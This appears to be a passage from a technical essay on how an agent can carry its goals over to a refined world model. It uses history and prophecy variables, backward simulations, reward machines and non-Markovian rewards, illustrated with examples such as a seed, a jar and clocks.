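In de Blanc's corridor, the middle cell of the new model matches the third old cell if the agent came from the left end and the second if it came from the right. His map doesn't distinguish these cases, but an agent that runs the old model alongside the new one can, at least for a while. If it valued the old cells by their numbers, it would give the middle cell a utility of 3 or 2, depending on its route, instead of an average of the two. It only needs to record which end it saw last.

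This works as long as the agent stays within two cells of that end. On a third step in the same direction, it sees neither end. The old model requires it to see one, so this observation breaks refinement. From then on, no old state fits the trace, and the theorem about deterministic old models doesn't apply because it assumes refinement.

The agent could wait until it next sees an end and restart the old model there, since each end matches only one old cell. This is enough for de Blanc's goal of standing at the right end, because the agent can see when it is there. For the goal with numbered cells, this method leaves the fourth cell without a value when the agent arrives from the left.

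It also isn't clear that the utility of the middle cell should depend on the route. The goal for the jar was about its past, so the agent needs a record of the past. In the corridor, though, both routes lead to the same place, and their utilities differ only because the old model had the wrong length. Suppose an agent with the numbered goal has come from the right and has to finish in the middle cell. It could walk to the left end, restart its old model, and walk back, which would raise the utility from 2 to 3 without changing where it ends up.

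## When the old state was settled too early: predictions of the future

Suppose an agent's goal is to have a live seed in a pot. In its old model, a seed is either live or a dud from the moment someone plants it. Live seeds always sprout and duds always fail, but nobody can tell them apart until that happens. The agent then adopts a new model in which planted seeds are all alike, and the weather over the next few weeks determines whether they sprout. In both models, the agent sees someone plant the seed and later sees it sprout or fail.

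The two models allow the same traces, so each refines the other. But there is no state map from the new model to the old one. The new model has only one state for a planted seed, and the map must send it to either "live" or "dud". If the map sends it to "live", it breaks when the seed fails, because the old model has no step from a live seed to a failed one. If the map sends it to "dud", it breaks when the seed sprouts.

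A record of the past doesn't help here, although the agent needed one in the jar example to tell whether anyone had taken off the lid. Only one run of the new model leads to a planted seed, so the state already determines everything that has happened, and this past is the same whether the seed will sprout or fail. Adding a history variable wouldn't change this, because under condition H4 a record can't prevent anything, and a planted seed could still sprout or fail whatever the record contained.

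*Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* (Hesselink, 2014) gives an example with the same structure, where one system chooses between two outcomes immediately and the other postpones the choice. Hesselink remarks that matching the late choice to the early one "needs prescience".

### Matching the models backwards

A forward simulation also fails, even though it can give a new state several old partners. A planted seed needs at least one partner, and each partner must be able to match whatever happens next. "Live" can't match a failure and "dud" can't match a sprout, so neither can be its partner.

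Lynch and Vaandrager also define a backward simulation, which works from the end of each step to its beginning. It must meet three conditions:

- Every new state has at least one partner.
- All partners of an initial new state are initial old states.
- Suppose an event takes the new model from s to t, and u is a partner of t. Then s has a partner from which the old model can reach u with the same visible event.

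The seed example has a backward simulation. A planted seed in the new model has two partners in the old model, "live" and "dud", and every other new state has one partner, the old state of the same name. If the seed sprouts, the old model could have reached that state from "live", and if it fails, from "dud". The condition also holds for the planting step, because planting a seed in the old model can lead to either "live" or "dud".

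Lynch and Vaandrager prove that a backward simulation exists exactly when we can add a prophecy variable to the new model and then find a state map. For the seed, the prophecy variable p has two values, "sprout" and "fail". In the extended model, a planted seed with p = sprout can only sprout, and one with p = fail can only fail. The state map sends a planted seed to "live" if p = sprout and to "dud" if p = fail. The transferred goal is then defined for a planted seed, with a utility of 1 if it will sprout and 0 if it won't.

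The traces stay the same because p can start with either value. But an agent can't look up a prediction the way it can look up a record. If someone plants the seed in winter, the agent may have to wait until spring to find out what the pot's utility was in winter. Choosing what to do before then is a separate problem, discussed below. If the new state described the weather in enough detail to determine whether the seed would sprout, the agent could calculate p from the state and wouldn't need an extra variable.

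### Ten values on a display

Abadi and Lamport illustrate the problem with a system that displays ten arbitrary values, one after another. In the abstract description, the system chooses all ten before it displays any, while in the detailed description it chooses each value when it displays it. Nobody watching the display could tell the difference, but before the first value appears, the abstract state contains ten values that don't yet exist in the detailed state.

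A prophecy variable can supply the later values. If there are ten values and each is a digit, the variable has ten billion possible values at the start. If the abstract state also keeps the values after they are displayed, and the detailed state contains only the latest one, the map needs a record of the earlier values as well as a prediction of the later ones.

In a later note on his paper with Abadi, Lamport recalls that computer scientists already knew a state map might need history variables when Jim Saxe found a simple example that history variables couldn't handle. Saxe devised a more complicated kind of mapping for it, but Lamport realised that he could keep ordinary state maps by adding a prophecy variable, which predicts the future. Lamport adds that Nancy Lynch later rediscovered Saxe's mapping and used it to eliminate prophecy variables, which suggests that the mapping was close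 to a backward simulation. Abadi and Lamport give a slightly different account in the 1988 paper's acknowledgements, where they credit Saxe with the suggestion that led to prophecy variables but say that the first example of this kind they had seen came from Herlihy and Wing.

### Undoing an input and copying a memory

Lamport and Merz return to the program that outputs the average of its inputs, but now only the averages are visible. One version of the program can undo an input before using it, and the other can't. The two versions have the same traces because an undone input never affects the output.

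Suppose the old model is the version without undo. An input of −2 is waiting in the new model, and the program may use or discard it. A prophecy variable predicts which. If the prediction is "do", the map puts −2 in the old state, and if it is "undo", the map leaves the old state without an input. Lamport and Merz extend this to a queue by giving each waiting input its own prediction. For example, if the queue contains 3, 2, 1, 4 and 7, and the program will undo all but the 3 and the 4, then the old queue contains only 3 and 4.

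The same map would transfer the goal that nobody ever enters a negative number. An input of −2 would violate this goal only if the program was going to use it. Before the program used the input, two identical new states could therefore have different utilities, depending on whether the program would go on to use it.

Lamport and Merz admit that their undo examples don't strictly need predictions. Since the inputs are hidden, the map can delay each old input until just before the program produces the corresponding output, when it is already clear that the program will use that input. This requires adding a stuttering step before the output. The delay doesn't work for the seed, because planting is visible and in the old model the seed becomes live or dud at that moment.

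Lamport and Merz's more realistic example is an algorithm by Afek and colleagues for copying a shared memory while other processes are changing it. Each writer has its own register. In the simplified version that Lamport and Merz use, a reader reads the registers one at a time and repeats this until two successive passes agree. In the abstract description, the reader copies the whole memory in a single instant between the start and end of its operation. The abstract state therefore includes whether the reader has made its copy yet.

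Say two of the writers are Ann and Bob. The reader has finished its first pass and has just reread Ann's register, finding the same value as before. Ann then writes a new value. If nobody else writes anything, the second pass will match the first and the reader will return Ann's old value, so in the abstract description it must have made its copy before Ann's write. But if Bob changes his register before the reader gets to it, the two passes will differ. If there are no more writes after that, the reader will make two more passes and return Ann's new value, so it can't have made its copy before she wrote.

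What Bob does next determines whether the copy has already happened. Lamport and Merz solve this with a history variable that lists the contents of the memory since the read began, and a prophecy variable that predicts which item on the list the reader will return. They also add stuttering steps so the copy can happen at the right moment.

### Why predictions need stricter conditions than records

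A prophecy variable mustn't change the new model's traces. Abadi and Lamport guarantee this with six conditions. P1, P3 and P5 are the same as H1, H3 and H5, with predictions in place of records. The other three differ, although P4 is H4 with time reversed. Here s and t are states of the new model, and p and q are predictions:

- **P2:** A pair (s, p) is an initial state of the extended model exactly when s is an initial state of the new model.
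- **P4:** If the new model can step from s to t, then for any extended state (t, q) there is a step to it from (s, p) for some p.
- **P6:** Each new state has at least one possible prediction, and only finitely many.

(Abadi and Lamport later relax P2 and P4 so that a prophecy variable can also add stuttering steps.)

Unlike a record, a prediction can prevent things from happening, as p = fail prevents the seed from sprouting. P4 ensures that some other prediction would have allowed them. This preserves the traces because, for any finite run of the new model, we can choose a prediction for the last state and use P4 to find a suitable prediction for each earlier state in turn, back to the first. P2 ensures that the extended model can start in that first state with whatever prediction we found for it.

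An endless run has no last state to work back from. We can apply the method to its first ten states, its first hundred, and so on, but the prediction for the first state might be different each time. The proof uses P6 here. If each state has only finitely many predictions, then at least one sequence of predictions works for the whole run, by König's lemma, a result about infinite trees with finitely many branches at each point.

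Abadi and Lamport show what can go wrong without P6. A machine counts up from 0 and may stop at any point, but it can't go past 9. A prophecy variable that predicts the maximum number of steps left works here. Without the limit, the machine can also count forever. Every run that stops still has a correct prediction, but no whole number is correct for the run that never stops, so adding the variable eliminates that run. An agent that added the variable to transfer a goal would become certain that the machine will eventually stop, even though it had learned nothing new about the machine.

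A history variable needs no such limit, because every run has a beginning and we can calculate the records from there. The past and the future aren't symmetric, because a run may never end.

Lamport and Merz found these prophecy variables hard to use, and report that they never managed to define one for a realistic example. Their replacement predicts which of a set of events will happen next. To add one:

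1. Let p start with any value in the set P of possible predictions.
2. Allow event i only when p = i, and then let p take any value in P as its next prediction.
3. Leave p unchanged when any other event happens.

P can be infinite. If one of the predicted events happens, there is a correct value of p for it, and if none ever happens, any value is correct. Every run, even an endless one, therefore has a correct series of predictions.

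A variable of this kind can still predict something impossible, such as a seed sprouting in a freezer, and the extended model may then get stuck. The stuck run is harmless if the new model allows things to stop, and the supplementary condition excludes it if the new model requires them to continue. Lamport and Merz point out that a specification is a test that complete runs pass or fail, not a procedure for generating them. But an agent that plans by generating possible futures one step at a time would have to find and discard these dead ends.

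### When a record and a prediction are enough

Abadi and Lamport's main theorem gives conditions under which history and prophecy variables always suffice. Suppose the new model refines the old one, and three hypotheses hold:

- The new model is machine closed. This means that any finite run its states and steps allow can continue into a complete run that meets its supplementary condition.
- The old model has finite invisible nondeterminism. Any finite part of a trace is compatible with only finitely many sequences of old states, not counting stuttering.
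- The old model is internally continuous. If it excludes a complete run whose trace it allows, then some finite part of that run is enough to show this.

Then we can add a history variable to the new model, followed by a prophecy variable, and find a state map from the result to the old model.

Machine closure matters because auxiliary variables work by adding to a model's states and steps. If a modeller allowed every possible step and put all the laws of the world into the supplementary condition, the states and steps would contain too little for the auxiliary variables to use.

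The counting machine shows why the other two hypotheses matter. Suppose the new model specifies only that the machine counts up and eventually stops, while the old state contains a limit on the count, which can be any whole number. Before the count begins, infinitely many old states fit the trace, so the second hypothesis fails. A prophecy variable would have to predict the limit from infinitely many possibilities, which violates P6.

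To see how internal continuity can fail, suppose instead that the machine may count forever, and the old state contains a bit that is 1 if the machine will eventually stop and 0 if it won't. The old model excludes an endless count with the bit at 1. But any finite part of that run also occurs at the start of a longer count that does stop, so no finite part is enough to show that the run is excluded. The bit allows only two predictions, yet Abadi and Lamport prove that no prophecy variable meeting their conditions can produce the map.

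Their proof of the main theorem constructs a history variable h, which records the entire past, and a prophecy variable p, which is a finite run of the old model that looks the same from outside as h. The state map returns the last state of p. Refinement ensures that at least one such run exists, and finite invisible nondeterminism ensures that there are only finitely many. This resembles keeping the old model running, except that the agent has to guess the old state when the trace doesn't determine it.

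The three hypotheses mainly concern endless runs. Lynch and Vaandrager's models have no supplementary conditions, and for finite traces their version of the theorem assumes only refinement. An agent that only plans for a fixed number of steps could rely on this version. To preserve endless traces too, Lynch and Vaandrager require the old model to have finite invisible nondeterminism.

### Predicting everything at once

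Hesselink wanted to avoid limits on the number of predictions. He gives the example of predicting a transaction's sequence number in a database. The number of possible predictions would be finite only if the database had a maximum number of transactions, and requiring one would be unreasonable.

His alternative, an eternity variable, takes a value before the run starts and never changes. Each state restricts what the value can be, and any run that violates a restriction is discarded. The only requirement is that every run of the new model has at least one value that satisfies all its restrictions. For the counting machine that eventually stops, the value could be the number at which it stops.

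With eternity variables, Hesselink no longer needs machine closure or finite invisible nondeterminism. He replaces internal continuity with a weaker condition, preservation of quiescence, meaning that whenever the new model can stay in its current state forever, the matching old run can do so too. He originally missed this condition, and says the completeness theorem in his 2002 conference paper was therefore incorrect.

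Lamport and Merz's prophecy constants are essentially the same idea. Using them means finding a family of state maps, one for each value of a constant n, rather than a single map. In the counting example, n is a number that the count never exceeds. If x is the current count, the map sets the number of steps left in the old state to n − x. A different constant could predict whether the machine ever stops, which solves the problem with internal continuity.

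They then sketch a proof that history variables, stuttering variables and prophecy constants always suffice if the new model refines the old one, assuming only that the language for writing them is expressive enough. The constant is σ, a complete run of the new model, and a history variable h counts the steps so far. Refinement guarantees that the old model has a run with the same trace as σ. The map returns the state of one such run at the step corresponding to h.

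Lamport and Merz say that their own construction defeats the purpose of a state map, which is to make reasoning about complete runs unnecessary. Every state in the construction contains a complete run, so the proof "just places a state-based veneer over a behavioral proof". Abadi and Lamport made a similar point in 1988. They could have dropped the second and third hypotheses by replacing P6 with a requirement that the added variable leave the traces unchanged, but proving that requirement would have been the same type of problem as the one they started with.

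If predictions can contain anything, an agent can transfer any goal whenever its new model refines the old one, but this adds almost nothing to the definition of refinement. By that definition, every new run has the same trace as some old run. The agent could therefore wait until everything had happened, find a matching old run, and look up the utility of each state, without learning how to interpret its present state.

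The construction also doesn't determine which old run to use if several match. For example, if both models allow a seed to lie in the ground forever without sprouting or failing, "live" and "dud" both fit the whole trace, and the utility depends on an arbitrary choice between them.

A claim that a goal can be transferred is therefore much more informative if it specifies the prediction required. In the seed example, the agent must predict one bit, which it can check when the seed sprouts or fails. In the memory reader example, it must predict the position of one item on a list, which it learns when the read ends. A prediction of the entire run may never be fully checked. Storing the entire past is also excessive, but an agent that has been watching could do it.

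### What is enough in each case

The kind of variable an agent needs depends on whether the new state retains its past and whether the old model settles something before the trace reveals it. A new state retains its past if only one run leads to it, which is the forest condition. An old model that isn't deterministic counts as settling something early, even if the trace never reveals what was settled.

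Lynch and Vaandrager's results also show when each kind of variable is useless. If the new model is a forest, as with the seed, a forward simulation exists only when there is already a state map, so adding a record can't help. If the old model is deterministic and the new model can reach all its states, as with the jar, a backward simulation exists only when there is already a state map, so adding a prediction can't help.

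The agent would need no extra variable if the change went in the other direction. Suppose it had started with the weather model and then learned that seeds are live or dud from planting. It could map both "live" and "dud" to "planted".

The table lists what is always enough if the new model refines the old one, with theorem numbers from Lynch and Vaandrager. For endless traces, the right-hand column also requires finite invisible nondeterminism. Some pairs of models need less than the table lists. For example, the drinks machine with two columns belongs in the bottom right cell, but adding the numbers of cans already gives a state map.

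| | Old model is deterministic | Old model settles something early |
|---|---|---|
| New state retains its past | A state map, with nothing added (Theorem 3.5). Example: learning that seeds are live or dud from planting | A prophecy variable (Theorems 3.18 and 5.16). Example: learning that the weather determines whether seeds sprout |
| New state forgets some of its past | A history variable (Theorems 3.11 and 5.8). Example: the jar | A history variable, then a prophecy variable (Theorem 5.18). Example: the ten values, if the old state keeps them all |

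## Goals about whole trajectories

The goals discussed so far assign a utility to the world at each moment. Many goals are instead about a whole trajectory, such as visiting every room of a building exactly once, or borrowing a van and returning it with a full tank.

For these goals, refinement already gives the agent something to score. Every complete new trajectory has the same trace as at least one old trajectory, so the agent can apply the old utility function to that one, without a state map or auxiliary variables. (Several old trajectories may match and have different utilities, which is a separate problem that comes up later.)

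Suppose the agent with the seed wants a live seed to spend at least a week in the pot. A planted seed has no state map, but if it sprouts after three weeks, the matching old trajectory has a live seed in the pot for all three, so the goal is satisfied. If the seed fails, the old trajectory has a dud, so the goal isn't satisfied. Judging the goal on a complete trace requires no prediction, because the trace already includes whether the seed sprouted.

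The drawback is that the agent can't score anything until it knows the whole trajectory, and some trajectories never end. If the goal is that nobody opens the jar from some day onwards, no finite number of days without anyone opening it can show that the goal has been achieved.

An agent can still plan this way by using the new model to generate complete trajectories, scoring each one, and weighting the scores by probability. But if two things can happen at each of 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 trajectories. Dynamic programming avoids enumerating them by working backwards from the last step and calculating one value for each state. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that it suits rewards that depend only on the agent's latest experience. To use it for a trajectory goal, the agent has to divide the goal into rewards for single moments, which again requires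 auxiliary variables.

### Rewards that depend on the past

Planning researchers usually describe an agent's problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward at each step. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) argued that this is often inappropriate, because people frequently want to reward behaviour that extends over time. They assigned rewards to formulas of a temporal logic and gave an algorithm that converts the resulting problem into an ordinary Markov decision process with more states.

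Past linear temporal logic (PLTL) describes the past with operators such as "previously" and "since". *Representing Rewards with PLTL* explains that a formula of this logic picks out a set of finite sequences of states, whereas an ordinary logical formula picks out a set of states. For "A since B" to be true, B must have been true at some point, and A at every point after that up to the present.

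The agent doesn't have to search its whole past to check such a formula, because

$$(A \text{ since } B)_t \;=\; B_t \;\text{ or }\; \big(A_t \text{ and } (A \text{ since } B)_{t-1}\big).$$

For a formula such as "the lid has been on since someone sealed the jar", the agent needs to store only one bit, which it updates from the bit's previous value and the present state. This matches Lamport and Merz's recipe for a history variable, which needs only a starting value and an update rule.

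*Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it. If the state includes whether anyone has asked, the reward becomes Markov without changing which behaviour is rewarded. The paper uses a logic with operators that look forwards in time, but the information added to the state is still a record rather than a prediction, because the agent evaluates each formula on the finite sequence of steps it has already taken.

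### Fetching coffee with a reward machine

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a more direct way to write such goals. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states, including a starting state. After each of the agent's steps, a labelling function lists the events that just occurred, such as "coffee" or "office". The machine then gives a reward and moves to its next state, which depends on its current state and those events.

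Suppose the agent moves around a grid and has to visit the coffee machine and then the office. The reward machine starts in state u₀, moves to u₁ when the agent gets coffee, and pays 1 when the agent reaches the office in u₁. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses this task with the following route:

| Move | New position | Event | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
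|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4, 6) | none | u₀ | – |
| left | (3, 6) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | office | finished | 1 |

An agent that walks straight down from (4, 6) to the office gets no reward, although its last move is the same as on the coffee route. The coffee route also visits (4, 6) twice, first at the start and then on the way back with the coffee. Suppose the agent discounts by 0.9 per move, so that a reward on the next move counts in full, one on the move after that counts 0.9, and so on. The rest of the route is then worth 0.9³ = 0.729 at the start and 0.9 on the second visit, and no function of position alone could give both values.

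The reward is Markov if the agent treats its position and the machine's internal state together as a single state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show how to build a model with these combined states. Whatever the machine's state, the position changes with the same probabilities as in the original model, so adding the machine doesn't restrict what the agent can do. In refinement theory's terms, the machine's internal state is a history variable.

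This history variable has only finitely many values, so a reward machine can't express some goals. It can give a reward of 1 for the agent's third visit to a cell, but it can't give a reward equal to the number of visits so far if that number has no limit. Reward machines also give fixed rewards, but in a mining task where the purity of the ore varies, the same sequence of events can earn different rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) therefore replaces the fixed rewards with probability distributions.

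### Moving a reward machine to a new model

This work suggests when a trajectory goal is easy to move, although none of it is about agents that change their world models. If all the events are visible, the agent can keep its reward machine unchanged, because both models describe the same events. For example, an agent that replaces the grid with a detailed floor plan can keep the same reward machine for the coffee task, as long as it can still tell when it has coffee and when it is in the office.

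If an event concerns a hidden part of the old state, the agent has to work out the old state first. For example, if the goal is to take a jar to the market while it is still clean, the agent needs a record of whether anyone has opened the jar, as well as the machine's internal state. Only the record makes up for something the new model left out. The machine's internal state is part of the goal, so the agent would need it even if its model never changed.

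An agent can sometimes use a record to avoid a prediction. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for watering a live seed. Giving the reward immediately would require a prophecy variable, but the agent could record that it watered the seed and receive the reward when the seed sprouts. If it discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step and the seed sprouts six steps later, the reward has to be 1/0.9⁶, or about 1.88, to have the same value as 1 at the time of watering. A finite reward machine can make this correction only if there is a limit on how long the seed can take to sprout.

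### What Markov rewards can't express

An agent cannot always avoid records by choosing its rewards more cleverly. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies (here, rules that assign one action to each state), a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. For each kind, they proved that some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express.

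One of their counterexamples amounts to the following. An agent chooses left or right, moves to a second state whatever it chose, and then chooses left or right again. The task is to choose each direction once, so the good trajectories are LR and RL and the bad ones are LL and RR. Let the first choice pay a(L) or a(R), let the second pay b(L) or b(R), and let γ be the discount. Then the totals satisfy

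$$G(LR)+G(RL)=a(L)+a(R)+\gamma\,[\,b(L)+b(R)\,]=G(LL)+G(RR).$$

If both good trajectories had higher totals than both bad ones, the left side would be larger than the right, so no choice of rewards works. But if the second state includes a record of the first choice, the agent can get a reward of 1 when its second choice differs from the first.

Abel and colleagues also mention the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. This example is weaker than it looks, because a policy assigns a move even to cells the agent never reaches, and no reward can distinguish policies that differ only in those cells. If the agent starts from a known cell away from the edges, we could make the straight routes the best ones by rewarding moves up in the cells above it, moves right in the cells to its right, and so on. But if the agent might start anywhere,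 every move has to be equally good in every cell, so the reward can't discourage turning. A record of the last direction solves this, because we can then subtract a point for each turn.

These failures aren't limited to specially constructed examples. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting there were some that no Markov reward could express. They also give algorithms that find a suitable reward if one exists and report failure otherwise, in polynomial time. (Abel and Ho restate the theorem as if every finite environment had an inexpressible task. The original claims only that some do, and an environment with one state and one action clearly doesn't.)

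Later work gives more precise conditions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that, under four assumptions about what a goal is, Markov rewards are enough exactly when the agent's preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility, and the fifth is about how delay affects preferences. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that rational preferences may also require a multiplier at each step that scales the value of everything after it.

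*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of writing goals and proves that reward machines and linear temporal logic can each express tasks that the other can't. Linear temporal logic can describe endless trajectories, for example by requiring that something eventually happens. Checking such a formula one step at a time may require an automaton whose correct move depends on what comes next, which causes problems for an agent that has to choose actions.

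Some goals depend on more than the trajectory. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) includes "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could have done as well as what it did. An example is always being able to return to the start. Refinement doesn't protect this goal, because the new model may allow less than the old one. For example, the agent may learn that a door locks permanently behind it. If it never tries the door, its trace still matches an old trajectory on which it could have gone back, and scoring that trajectory would give the wrong answer.

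### Justice, history and the course of a life

Philosophers have described similar goals without reference to planning. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguishes historical principles of justice from end-state principles. Under an end-state principle, whether a distribution of goods is just depends only on its structure, such as how equal it is, whereas under a historical principle it depends on how the distribution came about. Nozick points out that when we judge whether a prisoner has a fair share, we consider whether he committed a crime, not only what he has now.

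Nozick defends a historical principle, under which people are entitled to what they acquired justly from an unowned state or received through a just transfer from someone who was entitled to it. An agent that cares about this principle might adopt an economic model that lists only who owns what. Two societies with identical holdings would then be in the same state, even if a farmer bought his field in one and stole it in the other. To distinguish them, the agent needs a history variable that records how holdings were acquired. An end-state principle, which judges only the current holdings, needs no such record as long as the new model still lists those holdings.

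Nozick's principle of rectification requires working out roughly what would have happened without an injustice, so an agent applying it would at least have to know who took what from whom. Without this principle, one bit per holding might be enough to record whether the title is good, because Nozick defines entitlement step by step, with each transfer preserving a good title or spoiling it.

Arthur Danto's *Narrative Sentences* (1962) is about descriptions rather than values. A narrative sentence describes an event by referring to something that happened later, as in "The Thirty Years' War began in 1618." Danto imagines an ideal chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, including people's thoughts, and writes it down immediately. The chronicle for 1618 still can't contain this sentence, because the war hasn't yet lasted thirty years.

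If an old model had a state called "the Thirty Years' War has begun", a new model that left the length of the war open would need a prophecy variable to map anything to that state in 1618. Once the war had ended in 1648, a record of what happened in 1618 would be enough. Danto claims only that later events make new descriptions of what happened in 1618 true, not that they change what happened.

In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), David Velleman argues that the value of a life isn't the sum of how well off the person is at each moment. In one of his examples, a couple has ten unhappy years of marriage. In one version they divorce and each finds happiness with someone else, while in the other they learn from their troubles and become happy together. Even if the person is equally well off at every moment in both versions, Velleman thinks the second life is better because the bad years weren't wasted.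 Those years were just as unhappy at the time, but they contribute more to the value of the life.

To score the unhappy years as they happen, an agent would have to predict how things will turn out. But if it only needs the value of the whole life, it can record the troubles and add to the score later if the couple learns from them. As with choosing left and right, the value depends on the combination, so adding up separate scores for each year would miss it.

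### Clocks that run at different speeds

Two models can also divide time differently. Abadi and Lamport describe two clocks that display hours and minutes but keep the seconds hidden. The old clock moves forward one second at each step and the new one ten seconds. They display the same times, but the old clock takes 59 hidden steps before each change and the new clock takes five. A state map can match a new step to one old step or to none, so it can't account for all ten old steps that each new step covers.

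Lamport and Merz's solution is a stuttering variable, which adds steps that leave everything else unchanged. For the clocks, nine extra steps are needed before each ten-second step. The variable s is normally 0. The first extra step sets it to 9, and each of the others reduces it by 1. When s is 1, the real step follows and resets it to 0. If t is the new clock's time in seconds, the map to the old clock's time is

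$$f(t,s)=\begin{cases} t & \text{if } s=0\\ t+10-s & \text{if } s>0.\end{cases}$$

Between 50 and 60 seconds, this gives 51, 52 and so on up to 59, and then the display changes on the real step. Adding the extra steps afterwards wouldn't work, because the new display would change while the old clock was still at 51 seconds.

If the new model has the shorter steps, no extra variable is needed, because the old model treats most of the new steps as stuttering. But a goal that adds up rewards can still go wrong. Suppose the old goal gives a reward of 1 per minute, and the agent satisfies it for ten minutes, for a total of 10. If the new model has one-second steps and the agent collects 1 at each step, the total is 600. If the agent had no other goals, this wouldn't affect its choices, because every total would be 60 times larger. But if it could choose a single reward of 50 instead, it would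 have accepted under the old goal and would now refuse. The agent should collect 1/60 per second, or collect 1 only when a full minute has passed.

The same problem affects goals about the next step. "The light comes on in the next state" can become false just because the new model adds an intermediate step, while "the light eventually comes on" doesn't depend on the number of steps.

Discounts need a different correction. A discount of 0.9 per minute becomes

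$$0.9^{1/60}\approx 0.99825$$

per second. If the agent kept using 0.9 at every step, a reward one minute away would be worth 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.0018, instead of 0.9. Discounting also changes how much the agent should collect each second. If the old model paid 1 at the start of each minute, 60 payments of 1/60 would be worth slightly less, because most of them come later. The right amount per second is

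$$r=\frac{1-0.9^{1/60}}{1-0.9}\approx 0.01754,$$

compared with 1/60 ≈ 0.01667.

These corrections assume that the agent knows how long each step takes. If the steps vary in length, it has to discount by elapsed time, which may require a history variable that adds up the durations. Refinement doesn't help with this, because it ignores stuttering steps. Unless the observations include clock readings, two trajectories can have the same trace even if one takes a minute and the other a year.

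## Choosing actions when the old state is uncertain or still open

A computer scientist who uses a prophecy variable in a proof can assume that the variable's prediction is correct, but an agent has to act before it can check its prediction.

Research on hyperproperties, which are properties that relate several runs of a system, shows how a prediction can help. Suppose one player builds a run step by step. A second player has to build another run in which a lamp is on exactly when the lamp in the first run will be on one step later. The second player can't do this from the past alone. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) therefore gives this player an oracle that reveals, at each step, whether the other lamp will be on next. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (2022) proves that if the system has finitely many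 states and the property requires every run to have a matching run, finitely many oracles are always enough. A proof can use such oracles freely because it only has to show that a matching run exists, but an agent can't be given one for future events such as next month's weather.

The agent's problem depends on why it doesn't know the old state. It may lack evidence about the past, such as whether someone has opened the jar. Or the old state may depend on something that hasn't happened yet, such as whether the seed will sprout. The agent can assign probabilities in both cases, but its actions can change them only in the second.

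### Evidence about the past

Suppose the agent finds a closed jar that other people have handled, and thinks there is a 0.2 chance that someone has opened it. If its new model includes seals, it can examine the seal. The test is positive with a probability of 0.9 if someone has opened the jar and 0.1 if nobody has. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{opened}\mid +)=\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.1}=\frac{0.18}{0.26}\approx 0.69,\qquad P(\text{opened}\mid -)=\frac{0.02}{0.74}\approx 0.03.$$

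If a clean jar has utility 1 and a tainted jar has utility 0, the expected value of the transferred goal is 0.8 before the test. It falls to 0.31 after a positive result and rises to 0.97 after a negative one.

Weighted by their probabilities, these two values average 0.8, so the test alone gains nothing. It helps if the agent can act on the result. Suppose the agent just wants a clean jar on the shelf, and can replace this one with a new jar at a cost of 0.3. Without the test, it should keep the old jar, because 0.8 is more than 0.7. With the test, it can replace the jar after a positive result and keep it after a negative one, which gives

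$$0.26\times 0.7+0.74\times 0.973\approx 0.90.$$

The test is therefore worth about 0.1.

Filtering estimates the present state from the evidence so far. Smoothing estimates an earlier state, using later evidence as well. Suppose the 0.2 chance applied on Tuesday and, if the jar was still clean then, there was a 0.1 chance that someone opened it on Wednesday. The test on Thursday is positive. Filtering gives a probability of 0.78 that the jar is tainted now, while smoothing gives a probability of 0.56 that it was already tainted on Tuesday.

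The agent should use the filtered estimate to decide whether to replace the jar. It would need the smoothed estimate to report whether the jar was clean on Tuesday, or to score a goal that counts clean days. Although smoothing uses evidence that arrives later, it doesn't require a prophecy variable, because the jar's state on Tuesday depended only on what had happened by then.

### Watering the seed

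Now suppose the agent has planted a seed that has a 0.6 chance of sprouting. The transferred goal has a utility of 1 if the prediction p is "sprout" and 0 if it is "fail". For a new state s and a plan π, its expected value is

$$\sum_p P(p\mid s,\pi)\,U(f(s,p)),$$

which is 0.6 if the plan is to leave the seed alone. If watering raises the chance of sprouting to 0.9, the expected value rises to 0.9 as well. The agent should water the seed unless doing so costs more than 0.3.

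Under the old model, however, watering is a waste of effort because nothing after planting can change whether the seed sprouts.

When the agent uses the new model, "live in March" only means that the seed will sprout. Watering the seed in April can make it more likely to sprout, and so more likely to have been "live in March", without changing anything that had already happened in March.

The agent must recalculate the probability of each prediction for each plan. Suppose it instead drew a value of p at random, with a 0.6 chance of "sprout", and kept that value fixed while comparing plans. The seed would then have the same outcome whether or not the agent watered it, so the agent would conclude that watering is useless, repeating the old model's mistake. With the jar, however, keeping the probability fixed is correct, because no plan the agent makes now can affect whether someone opened the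 jar last week.

### The same possibilities with different probabilities

Refinement doesn't preserve expected values, because it concerns only which traces are possible. If the old model gives seeds a 0.99 chance of sprouting and the new model gives them 0.01, the two models allow the same traces, so each refines the other. The agent can use a state map to work out what a prediction means for the goal, but it has to get the prediction's probability from the new model.

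Sometimes no choice of probabilities makes the old model agree with the new one. If the agent decides whether to water without knowing which kind of seed it has, the old model's chance of sprouting must equal the chance that the seed was live at planting, with or without water. In the new model, the chance is 0.9 with water and 0.6 without. The old model can't match both numbers, although it allows every trace that the new model does.

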